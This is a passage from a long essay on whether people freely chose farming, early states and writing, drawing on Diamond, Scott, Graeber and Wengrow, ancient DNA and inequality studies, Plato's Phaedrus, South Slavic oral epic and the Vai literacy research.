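To see why, suppose that half of all children die at 5 and the rest live to 55, so life expectancy at birth is 30. If the number of births is the same every year, the average age at death in the cemetery is also 30. Now suppose that births grow by 1 per cent a year. The people dying at 55 were born fifty years before the children dying at 5, when there were only about 60 per cent as many births. The children therefore outnumber them in the cemetery, and the average age at death there falls to about 24, although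 life expectancy has not changed. Diamond himself says the population of Dickson Mounds was constantly growing, so the fall from 26 to 19 is probably the least reliable of his figures.

The first farmers may have done well. In eastern North America, people began to grow squash, sunflowers and other native plants on a larger scale about 2,000 years ago, more than a thousand years before the maize fields at Dickson Mounds. Penn State reports that the archaeologist George Milner found fewer deaths in this early period at ages when few people normally die. He calls the period "good times", with long-distance exchange and a rich ceremonial life. This fits Diamond's and Harari's accounts, which both include a few good generations. If it is typical, the people who took up farming mostly enjoyed its benefits, and the harms fell on descendants who had no say.

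### How hard foragers worked

Shorter, sicker people might still have thought farming worthwhile if it had saved them work. Besides the Hadza, Diamond cites a group of Kalahari Bushmen who spent only 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. One Bushman, asked why he did not farm like his neighbours, said, "Why should we, when there are so many mongongo nuts in the world?"

These figures cover only the time people spent getting food. They leave out cracking the nuts, cooking, fetching firewood and mending tools, so they don't measure people's total work.

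*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* found that Hadza foragers use about as much energy each day as people in Western countries, and that traditional farmers use more. It concludes that early farmers may have accepted extra work in return for a more secure food supply. This agrees with the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's view that foragers enjoyed an "original affluence" because they needed to work only moderately. But *Why Control Activity?* found no statistical difference between foragers and farmers without modern technology in the energy they spend on activity, relative to body weight. *Physical Activity and Modernization among Bolivian Amerindians* found that the Tsimane, who both farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands, were about as active as hunter-gatherers and, on most measures, about as active as other subsistence farmers.

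Hours worked don't always reflect energy spent, since a hunter may be exhausted after a short day. Physical work of this kind is also dangerous. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (Stieglitz 2024) reports that 36 per cent of Tsimane men have fractured vertebrae in the upper back, against 11 per cent of a comparison group in Los Angeles, and that 80 per cent of Tsimane have at some time cut themselves too badly to work. The Tsimane get most of their calories from crops, so this isn't evidence against foraging in particular, but hunters also use blades and carry heavy loads.

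Foragers' lives were probably harder than the lowest figures for their working hours suggest. Still, none of these comparisons indicates that farming made life easier. Bowles and Choi estimate that early crops returned fewer calories per hour of work than wild foods, which suggests that farming made life harder.

### The population ratchet

If farming brought more illness and no less work, why didn't people stop? In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer (2024) describe a process that people can reverse at first but not later. When few people live in an area, foraging is the better way to live. As numbers grow, each additional forager brings back less because others have already picked over the best places. As long as there is spare land, an additional farmer can clear another plot and harvest about as much as the last one did. At some point it becomes worthwhile to farm a little as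 well as forage. At this stage, people can still go back to farming less if their numbers fall or wild food becomes more plentiful.

But farming feeds many more people from the same land than foraging does. Once a population outgrows what foraging in the surrounding country could feed, its members cannot all go back to it, a lock-in called the population ratchet.

Populations grew once people settled, for several reasons. Diamond says nomadic mothers had to space their children about four years apart, because they carried each one until it could keep up with the adults, whereas farm women could have a child every two years. Lenton and Scheffer add that children are useful for farm work but seldom for hunting. Larger populations also produced more inventions, such as irrigation and manuring, which raised harvests and fed still more people.

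An example with invented numbers shows how slowly this can happen. Suppose a region can feed 100 foragers or 10,000 farmers (Diamond also puts farmers' population density at about a hundred times that of foragers). Fifty people live there when they take up farming, and their population then grows by 0.1 per cent a year. It grows by about 2.5 per cent in a 25-year generation (1.001²⁵ ≈ 1.025) and takes about 690 years to double to 100 (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.001).

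| Years since farming began | People | More than foraging could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 250 | 64 | 0 |
| 500 | 82 | 0 |
| 690 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 136 | 36 |
| 2,000 | 369 | 269 |

After about 690 years, or 28 generations, the group can no longer return to living on wild food, though nobody decided that this should happen. The group grows by about one person in the first generation. Parents who decide to have another child or plant another field are not deciding whether their great-grandchildren could live on wild food. Nobody would notice when the population passes 100 and returning becomes impossible. The harvest comes in as usual, and the region could still feed a hundred times as many farmers.

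At first, giving up farming would not be very hard. Six of the roughly 106 people in year 750 would have to move away, which they could do, like Locke's emigrants, if there were unclaimed land nearby. By year 2,000, nearly three-quarters of the population would have to leave or starve. People would be completely unable to give up farming only when the surrounding regions were also full.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Clearing woodland for fields and pasture leaves less wild food. If this reduces the number of foragers the region can feed from 100 to 75, the farmers can no longer all return to foraging after only about 400 years. Actual growth may also have been much faster. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a widely used model in which the first farming populations grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year until deaths caught up with births. Fifty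 people become 100 in about 70 years at 1 per cent, and in about 35 years at 2 per cent. An old woman could then remember a time when everyone could have gone back to foraging, and she might well have noticed how crowded the valley had become. But she could not have stopped the growth unless the other families agreed to have fewer children.

*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* infers from the proportion of young skeletons in European cemeteries that populations grew for about 720 years after farming reached an area, then stayed roughly stable for nearly a thousand. This evidence does not settle how fast they grew, but even at 0.1 per cent a year, a population would double in 720 years.

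### Peoples who declined farming or gave it up

Some people knew about farming and did without it. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow use such cases to argue that the move to farming was never irreversible. Dawn of Somethings' *The "agricultural revolution" was slow and reversible*, a reader's notes on the book, summarises several of them. The Yurok of northern California grew tobacco, so they knew how to cultivate a plant, and they knew about maize from their neighbours. But they did not grow it, and they gathered acorns instead of planting oaks. On Graeber and Wengrow's reading, the Yurok had considered agriculture and decided against it.

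The book's best-known case of people giving up farming is Neolithic Britain. The builders of Stonehenge came from a farming population that had stopped growing cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, but kept their cattle and pigs. Graeber and Wengrow take this, and the thousands of years that domestication took, as evidence that people experimented with farming and could change their minds.

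Critics think this overstates human freedom. *Babylonian Banter*, a post on the blog Do the Math, recounts a seminar where the blogger said that agriculture, writing, money, science and fossil fuels together formed a decisive trap. Some of the audience objected to the determinism, and the post describes admirers of Graeber and Wengrow as "allergic" to such suggestions.

The ratchet is compatible with both views. It allows people to give up farming while their numbers are low, so we should expect to find cases of reversal. A fall in population could also make a return to foraging possible. In the central Mediterranean, Parkinson and colleagues found that the boom after farming arrived was followed by about a thousand years of decline. If an epidemic killed a third of the 136 people in the example, the survivors would be few enough to forage again. But this does not help a region that already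 has thousands of farmers. The British case is only a partial return, because people who keep herds are still producing food.

The Yurok matter more to the question of consent. They could see what a crop required and what it yielded, and they had another way to live, so their refusal was better informed than the first farmers' acceptance could have been. Their refusal also weakens the claim that people took up farming wherever they had the chance, but it cannot show that a people who refused would be left alone.

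### When the neighbours farm

According to Diamond, farmers could drive foragers off their land because a hundred malnourished farmers can outfight one healthy hunter. Foragers kept only the places farmers did not want. Lenton and Scheffer describe a less violent process. Dense populations tend to spread into thinly populated land, so farmers could take over a region a few fields at a time without planning to displace anybody.

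Ancient DNA supports the claim that farmers moved, at least in Europe. Childebayeva, Rohrlach and colleagues (2022), in *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers*, analysed the remains of 32 people from a burial ground at Derenburg in central Germany, most of them about 7,000 years old. On average, about 93 per cent of their ancestry came from early farmers in Anatolia (now Turkey) and about 7 per cent from European foragers. The mixing happened about 24 generations earlier, probably while their ancestors were still in southeast Europe, and the forager ancestry did not closely match that of a forager who had lived near Derenburg. Similarly, *Ancient genomics* reports that an early farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago was genetically closer to southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived there at the same time.

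These results leave little doubt that migrating farmers brought farming to much of Europe, but they are weaker evidence of what happened to the foragers. If a region's 100 foragers had all peacefully married into a population of 10,000 farmers, the descendants' ancestry would be only about 1 per cent forager, much the same as if the farmers had driven nearly all the foragers away. Some foragers also seem to have remained and continued to mix with the farmers. The Iberian study found that predicted height rose again during the Neolithic, probably in part because farmers were having children with foragers.

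### Alexander's competition argument

Scott Alexander gives a more general version of Diamond's argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essay that contains the electric-shock society discussed earlier. He imagines rats on an island with enough food that they have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and more of their young survive. After enough generations no rat makes art, even if every rat would have preferred the old life. Whenever groups can compete better by sacrificing something they value, those that make the sacrifice replace those that don't.

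Farming is one of his examples. Perhaps foraging was healthier and more enjoyable, he says, and if everyone could have agreed to keep foraging, they should have. But each tribe could choose only for itself, and a tribe that refused to farm would lose its land to one that farmed. On this account, farming spread because farmers outcompeted everyone else, and it would have spread whether or not it was a mistake and whatever most people wanted.

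Even if every group except the dozen or so that took up farming independently had preferred to forage, farmers would still have filled the world as long as they could keep taking land from foragers. To prevent this, every group would have had to refuse to farm for thousands of years, or the foragers would have had to stop the first group that started.

The choice was usually less stark than Alexander suggests. Farming took about 3,000 years to spread across Europe, so many bands could forage for dozens of generations before any farmers came near. Foragers could also withstand competition from farmers for a long time where wild food could support large settlements or the land was too poor for crops. The DNA from Derenburg suggests that most foragers in that part of Europe did not take up farming when farmers arrived, whether because they refused or because they never had a real opportunity.

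Even where he is right, people may still have farmed willingly. Many farmers must have been glad of a full granary, and some foragers probably chose to join them. But if competition would have spread farming whether or not people wanted it, their willingness does not explain why the world came to depend on it.

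## Early cities and states, and whether people joined them willingly

People in southwest Asia farmed for thousands of years before anyone taxed their harvests. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Against the Grain* (2017), dates the first small states, with walls, tax collectors and social classes, to about 3100 BC in Mesopotamia, the land between the Tigris and the Euphrates. If states had been an obvious improvement for settled farmers, one would expect them to have appeared much sooner.

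Scott thinks most people had good reasons to stay out of states, and that rulers gathered and held their subjects largely by force. His argument has six steps:

1. Farming and settled life came thousands of years before states, so they were not enough to produce one.
2. A drier climate crowded people onto the best-watered land, where they depended more on cereals.
3. Cereals are easy to tax, so whoever controlled the harvest could feed soldiers, priests and clerks.
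4. Farmers who have enough to eat do not grow extra for somebody else. Rulers therefore had to compel them, and went to war to capture more workers.
5. Taxes, forced labour, war and epidemics drove people away, and rulers tried to hold them with walls and laws against runaways.
6. The people outside, whom the states called barbarians, often ate better, worked less and lived more freely.

Scott describes his conclusions as provocations and usually says when he is guessing. The evidence is much better for some steps of his argument than for others.

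### Crowded onto the best land

Hardly anyone disputes the long gap, which is even more striking in the wetlands of southern Mesopotamia. Towns there grew to as many as five thousand people, who fished, hunted, grazed animals, cut reeds and grew a few crops. According to Scott, no state appeared there for more than a thousand years. People who lived on so many foods were hard to tax and could easily move away.

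He relies on the archaeologist Hans Nissen to explain what changed. Between about 3500 and 2500 BC the climate became drier and the Euphrates carried less water. People crowded along the remaining channels, until about nine in ten lived in settlements of at least 30 hectares, or roughly forty football pitches. They also had less wild food to fall back on. The evidence for the drying and crowding seems solid, but the claim that they produced states is only an inference. In a largely favourable review, also titled *Against the Grain*, the archaeologist Guy Middleton (2019) calls the explanation somewhat deterministic. People who were short of water could in principle have shared it without forming a state.

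A broader comparison also suggests that it mattered how easily people could leave. ggd.world's *The Origins of States* describes a study by David Schönholzer and Pieter François that compared the productivity of land with that of the land around it. States tended to form where good land was surrounded by much poorer land, as in the Nile valley and the Basin of Mexico. In the American Midwest, by contrast, people could move to land that was about as good. The pattern fits Scott's view, because a farmer in the Nile valley who wanted to escape taxes had only desert to move to. But it also fits a less coercive explanation, since people on a small area of good land have more reason to defend it together.

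### Why rulers wanted grain

Wheat and barley ripen above ground and nearly all at once, so a tax collector who arrives at harvest time can see the crop, estimate its size and take his share as soon as the farmers have threshed it. He can store the grain, ship it by barge and measure it out in rations. Cassava and potatoes stay hidden in the ground, cassava for up to two years after it ripens, and he would have to dig them up one at a time. Lentils and peas keep as well as grain, but they ripen over a long period, so whenever he comes, much of the crop is either not ready or already eaten, hidden or sold. Scott points out that no state in the historical record depended on lentils or cassava.

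The oldest administrative tablets from Uruk, a Mesopotamian city with about 40,000 people by 3000 BC, fit this well. They most often record barley given out as rations or collected as taxes. Nobody knows how heavy the taxes were, but Scott infers from farming societies in general that they probably took at least a fifth of the harvest.

The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The origin of the state*, also conclude that cereals made hierarchy possible because somebody could seize them. They reject the older theory that farming produced a surplus, which then fed a ruling class. In *The Origin of the State*, a summary of their work on Broadstreet, they imagine a village where each family grows just enough grain to live on. Even without a surplus, a tax collector can take part of the stored harvest. The population will probably shrink, but he can come back next year. If early taxation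 worked like this, it is hard to see why villagers would have agreed to it.

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested Scott's claim on 868 societies worldwide. They placed the societies on a family tree of languages to avoid counting closely related peoples as independent cases. They then estimated how readily societies had gained or lost grain farming, taxes and states along its branches. A society counted as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community.

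Of the 90 states whose main crop was known, 76 relied on grain. But grain was far from enough on its own, since only about one in six grain-growing societies was a state, compared with about one in 27 of the others. In the model, only societies with grain became states, and they did so at a low rate. States were also about nine times as likely as other societies to give up crops other than grain. Intensive methods such as irrigation and manuring seem to have followed states more than they preceded them, which counts against the surplus theory.

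The 14 states without grain are hard to reconcile with this result, because they would have to have grown grain first and changed crops later. Most of them are in tropical Africa and belong to a single language family, and when Opie and Atkinson looked at that family alone, they found no link between grain and states. The link between grain and taxes is weaker still. Opie and Atkinson had tax records for only 83 societies, and the evidence became weak under one reasonable assumption about the societies' ancestors. They warn against treating their results as proof of cause and effect, and Middleton considers Scott's claim about grain open to debate.

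Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, suggests a simpler explanation. Grain feeds many people from little land, so grain-growing societies may have grown large enough to form states whether or not grain was easy to tax. This must be part of the explanation, since a ruler cannot do much with a few scattered families. But Alexander says many root and tree crops yield more calories per hectare than wheat or barley. If he is right, population density alone does not explain why so few states relied on those crops.

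### Captives, walls and runaways

Before states existed, people had a right to land, pasture and hunting because they belonged to a family or band. Scott argues that they had little reason to work once they had enough. The economist Ester Boserup argued that as long as people can find another way to live, they will work for a ruler or other master only if he takes away their freedom to leave.

Scott's best evidence of force concerns prisoners of war. Captives and slaves are the most common subjects of the early Uruk tablets after barley. One written sign for a slave combined the signs for "mountain" and "woman", apparently because raiders took women from the hills. As many as nine thousand women worked in Uruk's state textile workshops, at least a fifth of the city's people if the estimates of both populations are right. Most accounts describe these women as slaves, although some of them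 may have been debtors, widows or abandoned children.

Most specialists nevertheless think slavery was a fairly small part of the Mesopotamian economy. Scott disagrees, on what he calls "admittedly scarce evidence". The evidence is hard to interpret partly because several ancient words could mean either a slave or a servant. Resettled captives may also have become ordinary villagers within a few generations, so that the records no longer distinguish them. The records could therefore understate how much force rulers used, though by an unknown amount.

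The claim about epidemics is more speculative. Scott has a "hunch" that they explain many of the sudden abandonments of early cities. Early states typically had about four times as many people as the earlier wetland towns, so infections would have spread more easily. But many epidemic diseases leave no mark on bones, and the outbreaks he can document came much later. During a plague in Egypt in the 1320s BC, for example, farmers resisted taxes and often deserted their fields.

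There is good evidence that people ran away, though it too is late, from more than a thousand years after the first states. The laws of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, from the eighteenth century BC, punish anyone who helps a slave escape. Records from after 2000 BC list runaways as recently gone, long gone, dead or returned, and few seem to have been caught. Scott himself calls it highly questionable to draw conclusions about early Uruk from such evidence.

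By about 2500 BC most Mesopotamian towns had walls. Scott accepts that people had good reason to protect their homes and granaries, but he suspects that rulers also wanted to keep taxpayers in, as the historian Owen Lattimore argued about the walls of China. A wall can keep people in as well as out, so its remains cannot show why it was built. Scott acknowledges that his reading depends on showing that rulers worried about subjects leaving.

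### Was it better to be a barbarian?

For thousands of years, most people lived outside states. Scott estimates that as recently as four hundred years ago, hunter-gatherers, herders and other people beyond the reach of tax collectors occupied a third of the globe. He thinks many avoided states, or fled them, because people outside ate a more varied diet, caught fewer diseases and paid no taxes. This part of his argument has the least direct evidence, because people who moved about and built with wood or reeds left few remains and almost no writing.

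The philosopher Alex Sager (2017), in *Book Review*, objects that Scott says little about the vices of life outside the state or the good that states do. The geographer Christian Kull (2019), in *Review of James C. Scott. 2017. Against the grain*, says that critics could accuse Scott of glamorizing tribal life and treating all states as much the same. Kull admires the book and says he does not know the archaeology. But some of Scott's own material supports the charge that he glamorizes tribal life. Barbarians raided one another and sold their captives to states, so a woman in the hills who had never paid taxes could still be captured and put to work in a state's weaving shed.

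A review in *The Review of Politics* takes the second charge further, arguing that Scott revives an old picture of early states as uniformly despotic. This is partly unfair, because Scott treats statehood as a matter of degree, says that Mesopotamian towns seem to have had assemblies before they had strong kings, and stresses how little control rulers often had. Still, he assumes that rulers everywhere wanted much the same thing, which was more grain from more people. His theory barely covers rulers who consulted their subjects, or councils that taxed their own members to repair a canal.

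### What people may have gained

According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *the birth of city states and government itself didnt happen like we* (2017), Scott himself considers it likely that people first chose to work fields together and pool their grain, both for safekeeping and to help the needy. Working this way taught them the skills that a coercive state would later use, and accustomed them to supervision. Hume's chieftain gained authority in much the same way, by repeatedly being useful.

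Other accounts give these benefits a larger role. Farmers whose stored food attracts raiders need a wall, which one family cannot build alone. Southern Mesopotamia also had little timber, stone or metal, so its people had to trade for them, and somebody had to organise the boats and cargoes. Temples may also have drawn people. A hymn about the building of one great temple describes a time when debts were cancelled and a slave walked beside his master. Scott reads this as an exception that shows how masters normally behaved, and he is probably right. But the poor may still have valued a temple that gave them even brief relief.

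The best evidence for willing cooperation concerns irrigation. The economists Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring studied places in southern Iraq where a river had shifted its course. After the river moved away, these places became more likely to form states, dig canals and pay tribute. Households there could no longer water their fields on their own, so the community needed canals. The land had also become less productive, so a ruler who only wanted to seize crops should have lost interest in it. This suggests that some early governments began by solving a problem for the people who paid them tribute.

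But it doesn't follow that everyone agreed to the terms. A farmer who needs water from a canal will probably pay whoever controls it, just as Locke's traveller uses the highway. She may think the price is fair, or she may have no other water. A government can also serve some people while exploiting others. A landowner in Uruk got imported copper partly because captive women wove the cloth traded for it.

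Much of what people now value in states also came far too late to be a reason for joining the first ones. *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation*, a University of Warwick press release on the work of Mayshar and his colleagues, credits states with providing protection and law, which eventually made industrial prosperity possible. That may be a good reason for us to be glad that states exist, but people in 3000 BC could not have joined one to get modern benefits such as antibiotics.

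### Large settlements without clear rulers

Living among thousands of people is different from living under a government. In *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow collect cases of people who seem to have lived in large settlements without a government, or at least without kings.

From about 4100 BC, people of the Trypillia culture, in what is now Ukraine, built settlements of up to about 300 hectares, with a thousand or more houses arranged in rings around a large open space. Archaeologists have found some larger buildings that may have been meeting houses, but no palaces, royal tombs or central granaries. Population estimates range from a few thousand to well over ten thousand, partly because it is unclear how many houses people used at once. Some archaeologists think that many residents came only for part of the year. People may have gathered for safety, exchange or festivals. After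 some centuries they dispersed into smaller settlements, for reasons nobody has established.

Çatalhöyük, in central Turkey, is older and lasted for more than a thousand years from about 7100 BC. Its people lived in tightly packed houses of similar size, entered them through the roof and buried many of their dead under the floors. Archaeologists used to think several thousand people lived there, but some recent estimates are below a thousand, so it may have been more of a large village than a city. The nearby marshes offered plenty of food, and family ties to particular houses probably kept people there. Skeletons from its most crowded period show more infections and head injuries. Later residents spread out and eventually left the old mound.

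Teotihuacan was a city near modern Mexico City that grew to perhaps a hundred thousand people. Many of its early inhabitants seem to have fled volcanic eruptions farther south, so they may have had little choice about leaving home but some choice about where to go. Archaeologists have found no royal portraits there and no undisputed royal tomb. But its early residents built enormous pyramids and killed about two hundred people to dedicate one of them, which suggests an unequal society. After about AD 300, most residents lived in well-built apartment compounds. Around AD 550, someone burned the main temples and public buildings, perhaps in a revolt, and many people left.

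Given these cases, we can't safely assume that everyone who moved to a crowded place was accepting a king. Some people might have come for the festivals or the company, and their grandchildren might have had to pay taxes. But none of the cases proves that a settlement had no rulers. A few senior families could dominate a town without building palaces, and archaeologists might find no trace of their power.

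### Four thousand years between farming and lasting inequality

Farming made states possible, but evidence on wealth gives reason to doubt that the first farmers had any part in choosing them. In *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, the economists Bowles and Fochesato (2024) collected 185 estimates of wealth inequality in Europe and the Near East, from before farming to the Roman Empire, based on the sizes of houses and stores, landholdings and grave goods. Before the Bronze Age, which began there about 3300 BC, only a few societies were as unequal as later states have usually been. Bowles and Fochesato found no convincing evidence that farming by itself made wealth more unequal. Large inequalities did not become lasting until at least four thousand years after farming started.

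To explain the delay, they use a simple model in which a family's wealth depends partly on what the parents had and partly on luck. If β measures how closely children's wealth follows their parents', inequality (the variance of the logarithm of wealth) settles at

long-run inequality = inequality from each generation's luck ÷ (1 − β²).

In small farming societies that anthropologists have studied, β for material wealth, which measures how strongly parents' wealth predicts their children's, averages about 0.48. At that value, long-run inequality is about 1.3 times the inequality that luck creates in each generation, because most advantages fade quickly. If β rose to 0.8, the multiplier would be about 2.8, so inequality would more than double even if the effect of luck stayed the same.

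Bowles and Fochesato think the ox-drawn plough had this kind of effect. When people farmed with hoes, land was plentiful and a family's harvest depended mostly on how many of its members could work. With oxen, one family could farm much more land, so land and animals, which parents could leave to their children, became scarce relative to labour. Before that, communities may also have limited how rich any family could become. The archaeologist Ian Hodder, who led excavations at Çatalhöyük, has called some Neolithic communities "aggressively egalitarian". Early states, and later slavery, then helped the rich keep their wealth.

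Bowles and Fochesato describe much of this as plausible conjecture, and a large house is an imperfect sign of wealth. The timing matters more here, and it depends less on the model. Four thousand years is about 160 generations, so the woman who set aside barley for sowing could not have known about ploughs, tax collectors or weaving sheds. Even if she had freely agreed to farm, that would not count as agreeing to what later people did with farming.

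### What it means that people stayed

Unlike farming, states were built at least partly on purpose. Priests, strongmen and local chiefs decided to tax a harvest, dig a canal or raid a village for workers. They had never seen a state, so they can hardly have intended the world of states that followed. Most of their subjects made smaller decisions, such as whether to move nearer to the canal or leave after a bad harvest, though captives could not make even these.

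Outsiders who lived near an established state were better informed. A herder who traded in Ur around 2100 BC could see how its people lived and talk to any who had run away. Scott quotes a scholar's admitted speculation that peoples around Mesopotamia knew about its writing and officials and chose to do without them for some five hundred years. If so, they knew what they were refusing, as the Yurok did, and they did without it until conquerors imposed it on them.

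Going back was possible for a very long time. Scott estimates that early states could rarely collect grain from more than about 48 kilometres away, unless they could ship it by water, and that many people could move in and out of a state's reach. A farmer on the edge of such a state could leave much more easily than Hume's man aboard the ship. Whole regions also became less urban. From about 1800 to 700 BC, settlements in Mesopotamia covered less than a quarter of their earlier area. Historians disagree about why, so we can't conclude that people rejected cities en masse, but the decline does show that they could live without them.

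How much we can infer from someone's staying therefore depends on what would have happened if he had left. If a farmer with a few goats could walk to the hills in two days, and stayed through good years and bad, he probably preferred the town on balance. Even then, he may have stayed for his old parents or the barley in his field, and still have preferred to have no king. If he knew that a bounty hunter would come after him, his staying is much weaker evidence that he was willing, just as silence is weak evidence of consent when anyone who objects will lose an arm. Laws against runaways are evidence that some people wanted to leave and could, but they also make it harder to treat those who remained as willing.

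Leaving became harder as states spread and the land between them filled up. Scott dates the general dominance of states to about 1600, though he calls any date fairly arbitrary. Boserup observed that once land is scarce enough to control, masters no longer need to hold people in bondage, because they can deny them land of their own. A labourer may then be free to leave any employer, but everywhere he could go is governed by a state and owned by someone else.

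## Writing and literacy, from Plato's objection to compulsory schooling

The first farmers could not write, so no record survives of any objections they had to farming. A famous early objection to writing survives because Plato wrote it down in about 370 BC. By then, officials in Mesopotamia had kept written accounts for nearly three thousand years, but Plato was describing the drawbacks of writing at a time when most Greeks could not read and managed well enough without it.

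### Theuth and Thamus

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, which Harold Fowler translated in 1914, Socrates tells a story about Egypt. The god Theuth has invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and letters, and he brings them to King Thamus so that the Egyptians can have them. Thamus asks what each one is for. When they come to letters, Theuth promises that they will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories, and Thamus replies that they will do the opposite. Thamus and Socrates make three charges between them:

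1. Memory decays through disuse. People who trust in marks outside themselves will stop practising the memory within them. Theuth has discovered, in the version on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts, "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding".
2. Readers seem wise without being so. They will read many things without a teacher and appear to know a great deal, while remaining mostly ignorant and hard to get along with.
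3. A text cannot answer questions or choose its readers. Socrates adds this himself after the story. The figures in a painting look alive but stay silent when someone questions them, and a reader who questions a text gets only the same words again. The text also reaches people who have no interest in it, and it needs its author's help when they abuse it.

Socrates prefers conversation, in which a teacher can suit his words to the pupil and defend them. He compares writing to a garden of Adonis, a pot of seeds forced to sprout in eight days for a festival. A sensible farmer might plant one for fun, but he sows his real crop in good soil and waits eight months for it. Similarly, someone with knowledge will write for amusement, or to store up reminders for his old age, but will do his serious teaching through conversation.

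Thamus also tells Theuth that an inventor is too fond of his own invention to judge whether it will help or harm its users, so somebody else must judge. He takes that role himself and considers the Egyptians' interests, but nobody asks for their consent. Socrates never says whether Thamus banned letters, though Plato's readers knew that Egypt was full of writing.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Plato meant this criticism, since he made it in writing. The Tübingen school, a group of German scholars, takes him at his word and thinks he kept his most important doctrines for conversation. They cite the *Seventh Letter*, possibly by Plato, in which the writer claims never to have written about the subjects he takes most seriously. Jacques Derrida, in *Plato's Pharmacy* (1968), stressed that *pharmakon*, the word Fowler translates as "elixir", can also mean a poison, and argued that Plato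 could not keep speech and writing as far apart as he wanted. A blog post, *phaedrus part iv pharmakon and logos* (2014), finds no contradiction, because it treats the dialogue as the kind of writing Socrates allows, a playful reminder of what readers already know about love.

Plato also distrusted an education that relied on reciting Homer, as the psychologists Scribner and Cole (1978) point out in *Literacy without Schooling*, so he was not defending oral culture in general. He wanted people to question what they were told, and neither a recitation nor a book allows that.

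### What the singers could do

Some of the best evidence of what people can do without writing comes from Yugoslavia in the 1930s. Milman Parry, a classicist at Harvard, wanted to know whether anyone could have composed the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* without writing. He had already shown how heavily the poems rely on stock phrases such as "swift-footed Achilles". According to *Orality and Literacy*, from the Center for Hellenic Studies, he compared the poems with the heroic songs that South Slavic singers still performed, and concluded that Homer's poems had also been composed orally.

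These singers could perform for hours without a text. A forum post, *Does literacy remove your ability to be a bard*, describes one who sang an epic of 13,331 lines over several days. Singers composed at about 10 to 20 lines a minute, so the epic must have taken between 11 and 22 hours to sing.

He composed the 13,331 lines as he sang, rather than reciting them from memory. A singer knew the plot, a set of standard scenes such as a council or the arming of a hero, and hundreds of phrases that fitted the ten-syllable line. The songs had no fixed text. A singer might insist that he always sang a song word for word, but recordings of two performances differed.

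In *Writing and Oral Tradition* (online at the Center for Hellenic Studies), Parry's student Albert Lord describes what happened when a singer first dictated a song to a scribe. The singer had to stop after every line, or even partway through one, while his mind ran far ahead. The result was a written version of a song that had previously come out differently each time. Lord thinks the singer and scribe may have fixed the text without meaning to. He writes in *The Influence of a Fixed Text* that written versions can then influence singers and storytellers. A young singer who can read may take the printed version for the correct one and memorise it.

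Literacy can therefore lead people to learn more by heart while they lose the ability to compose as they sing. Thamus was right that a skill would disappear, though it was not quite the one he had in mind. The old men went on singing as before, but fewer young men learned how, so the society lost the skill even though no singer did. Lord blamed literacy for the end of the method, but schools and city life arrived at about the same time and gave young men other things to do in the evenings, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to reading.

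### Reading without school among the Vai

Nearly everywhere, people who can read have been to school, where they also practise answering odd questions from strangers. If readers do better on a psychologist's test, either reading or schooling could be the reason. In the twentieth century, many scholars credited reading. Plato had feared that writing would weaken the mind, but these scholars thought literacy made abstract and logical thought possible, and some drew a sharp line between the minds of oral and literate peoples.

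Scribner and Cole were able to study literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of northwest Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, with a character for each syllable. Men learned it from a friend or relative, usually to write letters. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history of Cole's laboratory, reports that about 20 per cent of the Vai could read this script, 16 per cent had some Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and 6 per cent had learned to read English at school. The fieldwork lasted from 1973 to 1978, according to Spinuzzi's (2018) review of the resulting book.

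The researchers first gave questionnaires and standard tests to more than 700 adults. People who had been to school did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all. The researchers then tested whether readers understood language itself better, by asking people to define words, reason from syllogisms and explain grammatical mistakes. Vai readers were slightly better at a few of these tasks, such as explaining grammatical mistakes, but not in general.

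Finally, Scribner and Cole watched how readers used the script and designed tasks that required the same skills. Some of the results below come from *Unpackaging literacy* (1978), a second paper about the project.

| Task | Who did best |
|---|---|
| Explaining a new board game to someone who could not see it | School students, then Vai readers, Arabic readers and non-readers |
| Understanding sentences that a speaker read out slowly, one syllable at a time | Experienced readers of Vai |
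| Recalling a list in order as it grew by one word at a time | School students, then Arabic readers |
| Recalling a list of words in any order | No significant difference |

Most of these differences match what people practised. Vai writers leave no spaces between words and do not mark vowel tone, which can change a word's meaning. A man reading a letter therefore says the syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense, much as the listening task required. Students of the Qur'an memorise it a piece at a time, and they did well at recalling a list that grew one word at a time. They retold stories no better or worse than anyone else.

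None of this suggests that reading weakens memory. But the Vai are a weak test of that idea, because they used writing for letters, accounts and lists of funeral gifts, and did most other things by word of mouth. Someone who writes a few letters a month still has to remember nearly everything else. The study cannot show what happens to people who write everything down.

It offers even less evidence on whether readers only seem wise. Vai readers mostly read letters from people they knew and their own notes, so they rarely learned anything new from a text. Their neighbours admired them for their knowledge of books, although readers reasoned no better than anyone else on the tests. That could support Thamus's objection, but readers also kept the accounts and family histories that others relied on, so the admiration may have been deserved.

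The Vai have a better answer to the charge that a text cannot reply or choose its readers. Vai writers could largely control who read their letters. People delivered letters by hand, valued them for keeping secrets, and mostly wrote to people they knew. Of the readers interviewed, 78 per cent had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. Writers also learned to make up for their absence. One introduced the business of a letter with "This is your information. I am asking you to do me a favor." When Vai readers explained the board game, they almost always began in the same way, by saying what kind of game it was before giving the rules, even when speaking to someone face to face.

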